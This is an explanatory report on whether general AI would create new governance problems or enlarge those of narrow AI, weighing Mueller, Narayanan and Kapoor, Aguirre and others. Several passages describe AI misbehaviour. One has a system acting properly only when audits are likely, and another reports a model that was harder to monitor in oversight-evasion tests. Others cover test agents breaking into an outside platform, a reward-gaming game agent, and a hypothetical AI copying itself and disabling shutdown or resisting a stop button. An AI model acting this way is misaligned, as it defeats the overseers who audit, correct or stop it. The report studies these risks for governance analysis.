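# Would General AI Create New Governance Problems or Amplify Those of Narrow AI?

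## What narrow AI, general AI and a "new" governance problem are

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and practices through which societies direct the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it developed around systems with a single job, such as software that ranks job applicants, a model that picks tax returns for audit, or a camera system that matches faces against a police list. Companies now sell models that handle many kinds of work, and some aim to build AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some writers expect such AI to enlarge the difficulties governments face today, while others expect difficulties that no present institution could handle. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "general AI" and seldom say what would make a problem new.

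### Narrow, general-purpose and general

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as scoring benefit claims or recognising faces. General-purpose AI is the kind of model behind today's chatbots and coding tools. One developer trains it, and many people then use it for different tasks. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people do. These categories depend on the range of tasks a system can do, not just its skill, so AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, is narrow even though it beats the best scientists at that task.

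Researchers have used the term AGI for almost thirty years without agreeing on what it covers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001. The most detailed attempt to define it is *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI". The paper rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

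| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
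| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, even if it is far better or worse on particular ones. It does not need to do physical work, and a system that could do the tasks counts even if nobody deploys it. Morris and colleagues use a separate scale for how much freedom people give the system, from no AI at all to a fully autonomous agent. They leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share a system must pass, though they guess that the share is very high but below 100%.

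Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises their criticism, object that the DeepMind scheme treats systems as either narrow or general. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grades generality in five steps. The difference matters for present models, which are plainly broader than a face recogniser but may still fall short of doing most things well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the institutional concern that the choice of tests and any later revision of the levels remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them. A legislature that attached legal duties to "Competent AGI" would be relying on a standard that a regulated company controls.

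The earlier paper compared systems with adults skilled at each task. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, now propose to test systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and to compare them with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system could beat the typical adult in that sample on all ten faculties and still do worse than the typical accountant at accounting.

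Other definitions require more. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a collection of expert views on governing AGI, defines it as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel and complex problems, about as well as people or better. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Morris and colleagues object that this leaves out abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence, and seems to require that somebody put the system to work. They place OpenAI's threshold at about the Virtuoso level, two steps above the Competent level that fits most other definitions. The economist Pascual Restrepo's definition is stricter still, requiring that computing power be able to do all economically valuable work.

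Each of these definitions settles part of the governance question in advance. If AGI is defined as software that rewrites itself and acts alone, it raises a problem of control by definition. OpenAI's wording implies displaced workers almost as directly. The DeepMind levels assume neither problem, so they are the better starting point for asking what general AI would change. Even careful writers switch between standards, however. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) introduces AGI as matching or exceeding people on all decision-making tasks, and a few pages later adopts the Expert level, the 90th percentile over a wide range of tasks. Human officials could still have a useful role in an agency whose AI met only the second, lower standard, but none if it met the first.

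Some critics would drop the term "AGI" altogether. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement, and quote Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, who calls the concept meaningless. They also cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, a criterion very different from the wording of OpenAI's charter.

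### Where AI stood in late 2026

The argument over definitions became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed it had reached AGI and left users to judge. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), which mocks his remarks as marketing, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. A regulator can learn very little from a declaration made on those terms.

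The models work as AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Astra can lay out a circuit board or draft a tax return inside ordinary software. The best-known measure of such work is the "time horizon" of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and finds the task length at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty by how long people take, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner.

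By May 2026 the best models had exceeded the range of METR's test, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing press coverage of the update, puts the longest tasks at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Models did worse on the update's tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

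A week-long software task is also a poor measure of a week's work in most jobs. METR compares the models it tests with a newcomer to the project, on tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Today's models are therefore an intermediate case: they are no longer narrow, but the evidence does not show that they can do essentially all cognitive work. They can provide evidence of how institutions cope when one product has thousands of uses or when software acts over many steps, but not direct evidence of what happens when employers and governments could do without people altogether. Evidence from narrow systems such as a benefit formula or a face recogniser is even less direct.

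### When a problem counts as new

A governance problem is a harm, or a serious risk of one, that an authority such as a legislature, regulator, court, agency head or international body has to prevent, limit or put right. For example, bad machine translations are a governance problem when they decide asylum cases, but not when they only inconvenience a tourist.

In this report, a governance problem is *amplified* when AI makes a known harm larger, faster or more frequent while its cause and remedy stay the same. It is *new* when its cause was absent before, or when existing remedies could not fix it even if fully applied. Much harm from present systems continues because nobody enforces the law or funds the regulator, and such neglect does not make a harm new. For example, a court with ten times its former caseload has an amplified problem if more judges would clear the backlog, and a new one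 if no number of judges would help.

A weakness of the test is that its result depends on how specifically we describe the cause. No problem counts as new if the description is too broad, such as "officials make mistakes", and every problem does if it is too detailed. It makes sense to describe the cause at the level where a remedy would act. If the same remedy works whether a clerk or a program made the mistake, the difference between them doesn't matter for this test.

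### A benefit office

An imaginary office decides disability benefit claims. Claimants send in forms and medical evidence, caseworkers decide, claimants receive a letter explaining the decision, and an independent tribunal can overturn it. The office might buy a scoring formula that adds up points from the form and refuses claims below a cut-off. It might instead give caseworkers a general-purpose assistant that summarises files and drafts decisions. Or it might hand all its work to a general AI system that gathers evidence, decides claims, pays them, answers complaints and revises its own procedures.

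Automation mostly changes the scale of error. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule gets her own files wrong, while a formula with a wrong weight gets every file of that type wrong. Either way, the cause is a misapplied rule, and the office must find it, correct it and reopen the affected cases. The assistant's errors are less consistent. It may misread one file and handle a near-identical one correctly, so there is no single weight to fix. The office must instead check samples of its work against the evidence, as supervisors do with human staff. Better software would not prevent every failure. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation in which a model correctly flagged fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags.

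Sampling also works on the fully automated office, provided that the people who sample are outside it and can judge a file for themselves. It fails if the system handles claims properly when an audit is likely and differently the rest of the time. Human offices also deceive auditors, but they need several people to keep quiet. An AI system would not, so the problem would be new. Whether it arises depends on misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, but added that the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

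Appeal can still correct the office's mistakes if the tribunal hears the claim afresh from the medical evidence, because it then does not need to know how the office reached its decision. Judges who may review only the office's reasoning have a harder task with the assistant than with the formula. They can repeat the formula's arithmetic, but the assistant's fluent explanation may not describe what produced the draft. A full rehearing would avoid that difficulty. If the tribunal adopts the same model as the office, the claimant is in effect appealing to the body that refused her, but the old principle that nobody should judge their own case already covers this. Appeal stops being a remedy only if nobody outside the system can still decide a disability claim, perhaps because the office stopped training caseworkers years earlier and the tribunal used to recruit from them. That problem would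 be new, even though each step towards it could have looked like an ordinary saving.

Responsibility changes most. An official approved the formula's weights and can answer for them. The assistant's developer didn't train it for any particular office and may change it overnight, so similar claims can get different answers in March and April even though nobody at the office changed a rule. Agencies have bought software from outside suppliers before, and the ordinary tools of fixing the version by contract and testing before each update may be enough. With the fully automated office, the law can still make the agency pay for wrongful refusals, as employers pay for the wrongs of their staff. But a government that wanted to cut off its opponents' benefits once needed caseworkers to do it, and some of them might have refused or gone to a newspaper. Without caseworkers, appeals and compensation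 would come only afterwards, and only if the government left the tribunal alone. A legislature could keep human officials at the points where refusal matters, but it would have to decide to do so, whereas employing caseworkers used to provide that check automatically.

### The views in dispute

The main views differ on how far such changes in kind extend. On one view, general AI brings no new kind of problem, because the harms come from what people and organisations do with it and the means of dealing with them already exist. On the opposing view, it creates unprecedented problems, which existing institutions would respond to too late or with the wrong tools. A third view is that the danger lies in gradual growth, where each step looks like more of the same but old problems turn into new ones as institutions come to depend less on people. The disputes concern work and the taxes raised from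 it, automated public services, what states can do and which people they need to do it, and systems that act on their own. There are also legal disputes over whether domestic rules written for particular uses, and international bodies set up for other technologies, could cover a system with no particular use.

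## The view that general AI brings no new kind of problem

Writers hold this view for two different reasons. Milton Mueller, the scholar of internet governance who calls AGI a meaningless concept, denies that AI can become general in the sense that the gravest warnings depend on. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become far more capable, but they expect it to spread slowly and existing institutions to cope, as they did with electricity. Either argument could be wrong without the other being wrong. For example, a single system able to do most office work would count against Mueller's argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right if offices took decades to reorganise around it.

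### Mueller's three fallacies

Mueller, who teaches public policy at Georgia Tech, set out his case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) presented an earlier version. Mueller sees no threshold at which narrow AI becomes general AI. Programs take on more kinds of task over time, but in his view they never change from tools into independent, all-powerful actors. He calls AGI an "unscientific myth" and traces it to three fallacies: unlimited generality, human-like motives and unlimited power.

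Unlimited generality is the assumption that machine intelligence can keep broadening until it covers everything. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, which draws on a Georgia Tech press release, reports one critic's complaint that computer scientists cannot agree whether AGI would match human intelligence or surpass it, and that either claim depends on what human intelligence is. A machine that calculates faster than any person does not necessarily have every other mental ability. This objection is strong against claims that AI could do literally anything, but weaker against the DeepMind levels, which require a Competent system only to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A system with firm limits could meet that standard and still displace most of a benefit office's staff.

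The fallacy about motives is anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting machines with goals, desires and an urge to survive. Mueller's example is a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for points, so it learned to circle the course, which scored more than finishing the race. The program had no will of its own, and the scoring rule was at fault. Mueller has seen the same thing in his work on regulated industries, where clever people satisfy the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose. "Alignment gaps happen in all kinds of contexts, not just AI," he says. If he is right, misalignment is an existing problem that general AI would amplify, because it comes from a badly written target and the remedy is to rewrite that target.

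The assumption of unlimited power is that a machine able to out-think people could also overpower them. Mueller replies that a data centre needs electricity, maintenance and machinery that acts in the physical world, all of which people supply. For example, a program might forecast storms better than any meteorologist and still be unable to move one. Somebody would first have to build equipment that could alter the atmosphere on that scale, find the energy to run it, and get the consent of the countries affected.

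Both replies are weaker when people give an AI system the access it needs. A system that runs a benefit office could stop a claimant's payments without robots, because the office has already connected it to the payment system. It would not need a desire for power either, since a badly specified goal would be enough. Reprogramming works if somebody notices the fault in time, but faults during testing can affect outside systems. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mueller could fairly answer that the mistake in such cases is a human decision about which systems to connect, and that governments can regulate that decision without any theory of general intelligence.

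This is close to his own recommendation to govern particular applications. Copyright law can deal with developers who copy other people's work to train models, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the medical profession can oversee AI in medicine. He thinks talk of AGI draws attention away from these uses and encourages sweeping, possibly authoritarian, controls over all information technology. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, had already rejected "AI" as a name for what should be governed. He argued that what people call AI is a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software, and that it creates no distinctive governance problems.

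The linguist Emily Bender reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the term "artificial intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) describes it as a marketing term from its first use, in a 1955 grant proposal that had to tie together several unrelated research problems. It now covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs and face matching, which share no single technology. It would therefore be hard to define what a law about "AI" as such applied to. But this criticism fits a collection of narrow systems better than it fits today's general-purpose models. The same model can draft a benefit decision, summarise a patient's notes and write software, so a single flaw can appear in three sectors whose regulators have no reason to talk to one another.

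Other critics leave open whether AGI is possible but object to treating it as the goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list six "traps" through which an excessive focus on AGI hinders sound research. One of the paper's co-authors reports in Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* that 77% of experts polled by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the promise of AGI as a sales pitch to investors. These are good reasons to distrust a company's announcements, but they do not settle what general AI would do, because a firm can have a financial interest in a prediction that turns out to be true.

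### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a case that does not depend on AI's capabilities staying limited. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society. They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should control. Watters (2026), a critic of AI, objects to the word "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, while many believers in AGI take it to mean "unimportant". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made the contrast with superintelligence clear.

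Their central claim is that several slow steps separate the invention of a technology from its effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) goes through the same steps for electricity.

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Principles of electromagnetism | Large language models, which learn from text | Researchers crowd around familiar ideas, and computing is costly |
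| Innovation, meaning useful products | Electrical appliances | Coding agents | Products need trials in the real world, where mistakes are expensive |
| Adoption by a person or firm | Factory owners replace steam engines | Programmers learn to direct agents | Users need time to change habits and learn the risks |
| Diffusion through society | Firms rebuild factories around the production line | Hardly begun | Organisations, laws and social norms change slowly |

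The limit on invention is the weakest of these. Narayanan and Kapoor note that one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of a decade. They also cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas gain recognition less easily in fields that publish more. METR's measurements for 2026 show little sign that this limit has slowed the models' progress. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think both benefits and harms come mainly from deployment.

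Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in methods as a "ladder of generality", in which each rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer do a new task. Earlier machines needed new hardware for a new task, while a programmable computer needs new instructions. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, replaces many of those instructions with examples. A language model can often do a new task from a request in ordinary words. People who have not yet reached the next rung tend to think it is the final one. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference had programmable computers and supposed that the rest was software. They hoped to make significant progress towards machine intelligence with ten people in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore agree with Mueller that there is no special threshold, though they think generality is real and increasing.

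The top of the ladder would be a system that does everything "out of the box", so that nobody has to develop applications. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the effort of building an application has fallen sharply in some fields, such as translation and board games, but not in those where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the task well. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. That process took over two decades because developers could not let an unsafe car practise at scale. In most organisations, much of what workers know is also not written down, so developers have to learn it on site, sector by sector.

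A medical example shows why success in testing may not carry over to practice. Epic, which supplies hospital software, built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In the test records, a prescription often meant that the doctor already suspected sepsis, so the tool was in effect relying on the doctor's own diagnosis.

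Narayanan and Kapoor find similar caution in other high-stakes decisions. With colleagues, they listed about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, in areas such as criminal risk, insurance and child maltreatment. Most used statistical techniques that are decades old, usually simple regression on a few chosen factors, and none used the methods behind modern language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay to safety, since it is harder to foresee how a complicated model will fail, and to regulators such as the FDA. This is good evidence that advanced methods are slow to reach public decisions, but weaker evidence that harm is slow to follow, because an agency can harm thousands of people with a regression formula from the 1980s.

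Outside these fields, they rely on figures for actual use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most used it rarely, so it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 of a percentage point. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults three years after their mass-market launch, but they cost far more than a chatbot account, and the comparison does not account for how much people used either. The guide adds that nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, so access alone does not amount to diffusion. However, these figures describe chatbots, and working hours are a poor measure of agents that keep running after the user stops work.

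### The forty-year factory

The argument relies most on the historical case of electrification. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through belts and gears, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. The first owners to buy electric power used it in place of the steam engine, changed nothing else, and gained very little. Because electricity could power each machine directly, manufacturers could arrange the machines in the order of production, but only by redesigning the building and reorganising the work. Workers in the new plants had more autonomy, and employers had to hire and train them differently. The economic historian Paul David found that the gains did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station.

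A delay like that gives governments time to write labour laws, train inspectors and see which fears were justified, but the problems that follow may still be new. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the Industrial Revolution brought crowded cities, harsh working conditions and, in reaction, socialism. They also mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Afterwards, regulators introduced new circuit breakers to halt trading. Under the definition used here, a hazard is at least partly new if it needs a remedy that did not exist before. "Normal technology" is therefore more a claim that existing institutions can work out new remedies in time than a claim that the problems will be old.

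### Capability and reliability

Narayanan's keynote gives a more recent reason to expect delay. His group at Princeton measured about a dozen aspects of reliability under four headings: whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell when it has failed, and fails in recoverable ways. In models that three leading companies released over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

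Two AI assistants that both score 70% for accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. In a benefit office, one might always handle seven kinds of claim correctly and always fail on three, so the manager could give it the seven and leave the rest to caseworkers. The other might fail unpredictably on three in ten claims of any kind, so someone would have to check them all. Narayanan says that ordinary tests of agents score the two alike. He concludes that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and doing high-stakes work. The measurements predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the gap may have changed since.

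Unreliable software spreads slowly only if buyers care about reliability. Some don't, or learn too late that what they bought is unreliable. Narayanan says many companies that rushed to automate their processes are now discovering the consequences, including legal liability when an agent deletes live data. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. In these cases the "speed limit" on adoption depends on buyers being prudent, and a government in a hurry can ignore it.

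### Who holds the power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. The distinction gave Klein's (2026) interview with Narayanan its title, *Intelligence Isn't Power*. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so improvements in AI also increase what people can do. People who warn about loss of control usually argue that greater capability will lead to greater power, and then to disaster. Many AI safety researchers assume that AI systems will gain this power and try to make sure that powerful systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring the power.

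They think engineers already know much about how to do this. An operator can audit a system before and during use, give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install cut-outs that stop it automatically when it leaves safe limits. Requiring a person to approve every decision is a poor substitute, since the approver soon starts approving decisions without checking them, or a competitor drops the requirement. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking the results, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines.

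If people keep that control, the worst harms come from how they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor list discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the loss of jobs in particular occupations, with AI "merely serving as an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society". Even a race between companies to cut corners on safety would not be new. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators competed this way until regulation made them bear the cost of accidents. The self-driving company Cruise took more risks than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

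The essay gives social media as a counterexample. Regulators were slow to act on social media, where it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular product, and some uses of AI will be more like social media than like cars. The essay also leaves out military AI, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it means that the reassurance does not cover a government's use of AI in its armed forces.

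### Resilience or nonproliferation

The two views of AI lead to opposite policies. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example by controlling chip exports, licensing developers, or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience prepares society to absorb and recover from harm, whoever causes it. Limiting access is safer if a future system might escape its makers' control. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that concentration makes things worse if the danger is people using AI against one another. A few companies gain power over everyone else, and only their own staff can study the models closely. One flaw can also expose every customer at once, as when computer worms spread among Windows users in the 2000s.

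People who hold this view also doubt that developers can build a model that refuses all harmful requests. If someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, nothing in the request shows whether the email is for an advertising campaign or a phishing attack, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving away a password. The effective defences are outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block fraudulent sites, and staff training. These defences worked against criminals before AI, and firms can strengthen them against criminals who use it.

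Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also argue that limiting the spread of AI capabilities would be hard to enforce. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and at times military force, even though the need for enriched uranium makes bombs easier to control. AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the main techniques are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rivals to match the leading models within months. They consider controls on chip exports fairly modest, but think a serious attempt to keep capabilities out of circulation would require governments to license models, restrict open ones and perhaps control researchers' movement.

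They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software, proposed that it contain a back door for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and online banking now depends on encryption.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and consider three of them worth adopting whatever AI turns out to be:

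- Protecting the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
- Direct protections, such as early-warning systems, mandatory reports of serious incidents, help for defenders who want to use AI, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

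The remaining measures would spread AI more widely, such as by encouraging competition and open models and dividing oversight among several regulators. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that these would make a superintelligent system harder to control. It still recommends them, but cautiously and with a readiness to reverse course. That admission helps a legislator see how much of the programme people who disagree about AGI could pass together. Narayanan and Kapoor were already working on a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people.

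The journalist Derek Thompson challenged this part of the case in May 2026, when he asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he accepts their view of the labour market, where jobs that looked vulnerable were still growing, but not their view of safety. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including bans on the sale of some products.

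In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the slow spread of AI through organisations offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker has no organisation to reform. The danger there depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. In their 2025 essay they wrote that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders. They are more cautious in the reply, where they say that AI might upset the balance for a time, as the early internet did when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They still point out that defenders have for years used tools far better than any human at finding certain flaws, with no restrictions on who could have them. To guard against biological weapons, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not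 the attacker used AI.

Somebody has to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a US federal government hampered by veto points and procedure, and say it has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support. This neglect does not make the problem new. But securing every hospital network takes years, and they estimate that restrictions gain only a few months. Hospitals that are still unsecured after that get little protection from the fact that a remedy is known.

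### Where AI may not resemble electricity

Unlike electric motors, which did not design better motors, AI systems already help to build AI. A system that could do the whole job might improve itself repeatedly, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers this the main point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree because they think the important limits lie outside the AI system. A new cancer drug may need trials on thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, however clever its designer. Chaos in the atmosphere prevents anyone from forecasting the weather precisely a year ahead, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many social predictions have similar limits.

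In the July keynote, Narayanan also asks what a company would mean by announcing self-improvement. At one extreme, it might mean an automated search through small changes to a model's design, which computer scientists have run for years. At the other, it might mean replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas feed into AI. He expects early gains in speed and efficiency, which a program can score, and much slower gains where success is a matter of judgment. METR's November results fit this, since models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 on two case studies. They say in its title that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

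The argument from outside limits is strongest where the delay is physical or political. More intelligence cannot make a patient's tumour respond sooner, and a legislature can take as long as it likes to vote. But much of what slowed electrification was largely cognitive work, as managers had to design new layouts, write new procedures and teach people to follow them. General AI could, by definition, do most of this work. *AI is not a normal technology*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), suggests that paying people to be recorded at work and training the next model on the recordings could capture unwritten knowledge as well. Narayanan and Kapoor have strong evidence that today's models spread slowly, but it does not fully apply to a system that could reorganise the office itself.

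A related objection is that firms may not need to redesign their work for software agents as factories did for electric motors. An agent can open the same files, answer the same emails and use the same programs as the employee it replaces, whereas a motor could not take a worker's place at the bench. A firm could then substitute agents one post at a time. A new firm could start with agents and have no old layout to replace.

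Narayanan replies that factory owners also expected a drop-in replacement and were disappointed. He uses software engineering as his test because programmers adopted AI early. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, and understanding, maintaining and taking responsibility for released software, and AI has not reduced that part. By the summer of 2026 he saw no sign that coding agents were replacing software engineers, and he blamed layoffs on companies' financial troubles. His answer is convincing while agents need close supervision. If they become dependable, his argument would depend largely on the requirement that a person be accountable for the result, which a legislature can impose or drop.

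theahura reduces the whole dispute to whether AI can come to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it can, the supervisory jobs disappear along with the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the proper rival to AI acting alone is a person equipped with AI, who will usually do at least as well. They allow exceptions: in chess, a human partner can now hardly do better than accept the machine's move. But they think few real tasks are like chess, and they have staked two predictions on it. AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Clear failure on either would count against them, and failure on persuasion would matter more, since people who are easily talked out of their safeguards cannot be relied on to keep control.

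The pair kept their view through the advances of 2026, having said beforehand that a new model should not change it. In July Narayanan accepted that AGI had arrived in one sense, because existing models could already transform the economy once people removed the obstacles to using them. He thinks removing those obstacles will take a couple of decades. He also said that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. In the guide, the pair write that if they are wrong, they expect to be entirely wrong, and they think this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

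Their forecast also depends on people refusing certain uses of AI. When asked to imagine AI systems that own companies and hire and fire people, Narayanan called this a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, even if the systems were perfectly aligned. He wants governments to prevent it, which he said would take hard political work, and he does not claim that existing institutions could govern such companies.

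## The view that general AI creates problems without precedent

Other writers expect the kind of discontinuity that Narayanan allows for, such as AI that improves itself. They think general AI would have abilities that no narrow system has, and that institutions used to slower technologies could not deal with the results. Some want governments to stop anyone from building it, while others want governments to prepare for it.

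### What narrow AI lacks

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), describes full AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of top human experts. A chess program is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot is general but needs a person to direct it. In his view, the combination would let employers replace people outright. This standard is far above DeepMind's Competent level, and because it requires autonomy, it builds part of the control problem into the definition of AGI.

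When a machine takes over one occupation, governments can pay for the workers to retrain for another. Aguirre argues in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an online chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, that retraining fails if AI can do the next job better too. Governments would then have to find another income for people who live on wages. General AI could also remove, throughout the state, the political check that caseworkers provided in the benefit office. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even dictators depend on supporters who can abandon them, but an army and civil service of obedient AI would not abandon them.

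General AI would also pursue goals with little direction, and these might not be the goals its developers intended. Carmakers recall faulty cars, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a recall could fail against a misaligned system that can recognise a test, because it might behave well until it had copied itself and compromised whatever could shut it down. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop button" or similar control. The legal scholar Yeliz Figen Doker, in *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (2025), considers this requirement too optimistic for AGI, which might resist being stopped.

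Aguirre argues that almost any goal, hostile or not, is easier to achieve with more resources, more power and no off switch, much as companies that seek profit end up lobbying against regulation. In that case, Mueller's remedy of rewriting the target would work only if the system let its operators do so.

Anyone who has a general AI's software can copy it and run it faster than humans can think. The policy researcher Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Police who investigated them one at a time would fall behind, and the model's developer might have little duty to prevent the next 10,000. In the Keep The Future Human chapter, Aguirre asks what a chief executive could still control if everyone else in the company worked a hundred times faster, and what would happen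 to the courts if filing a lawsuit cost almost nothing. More judges would help only until AI systems wrote claims faster than any number of judges could read them.

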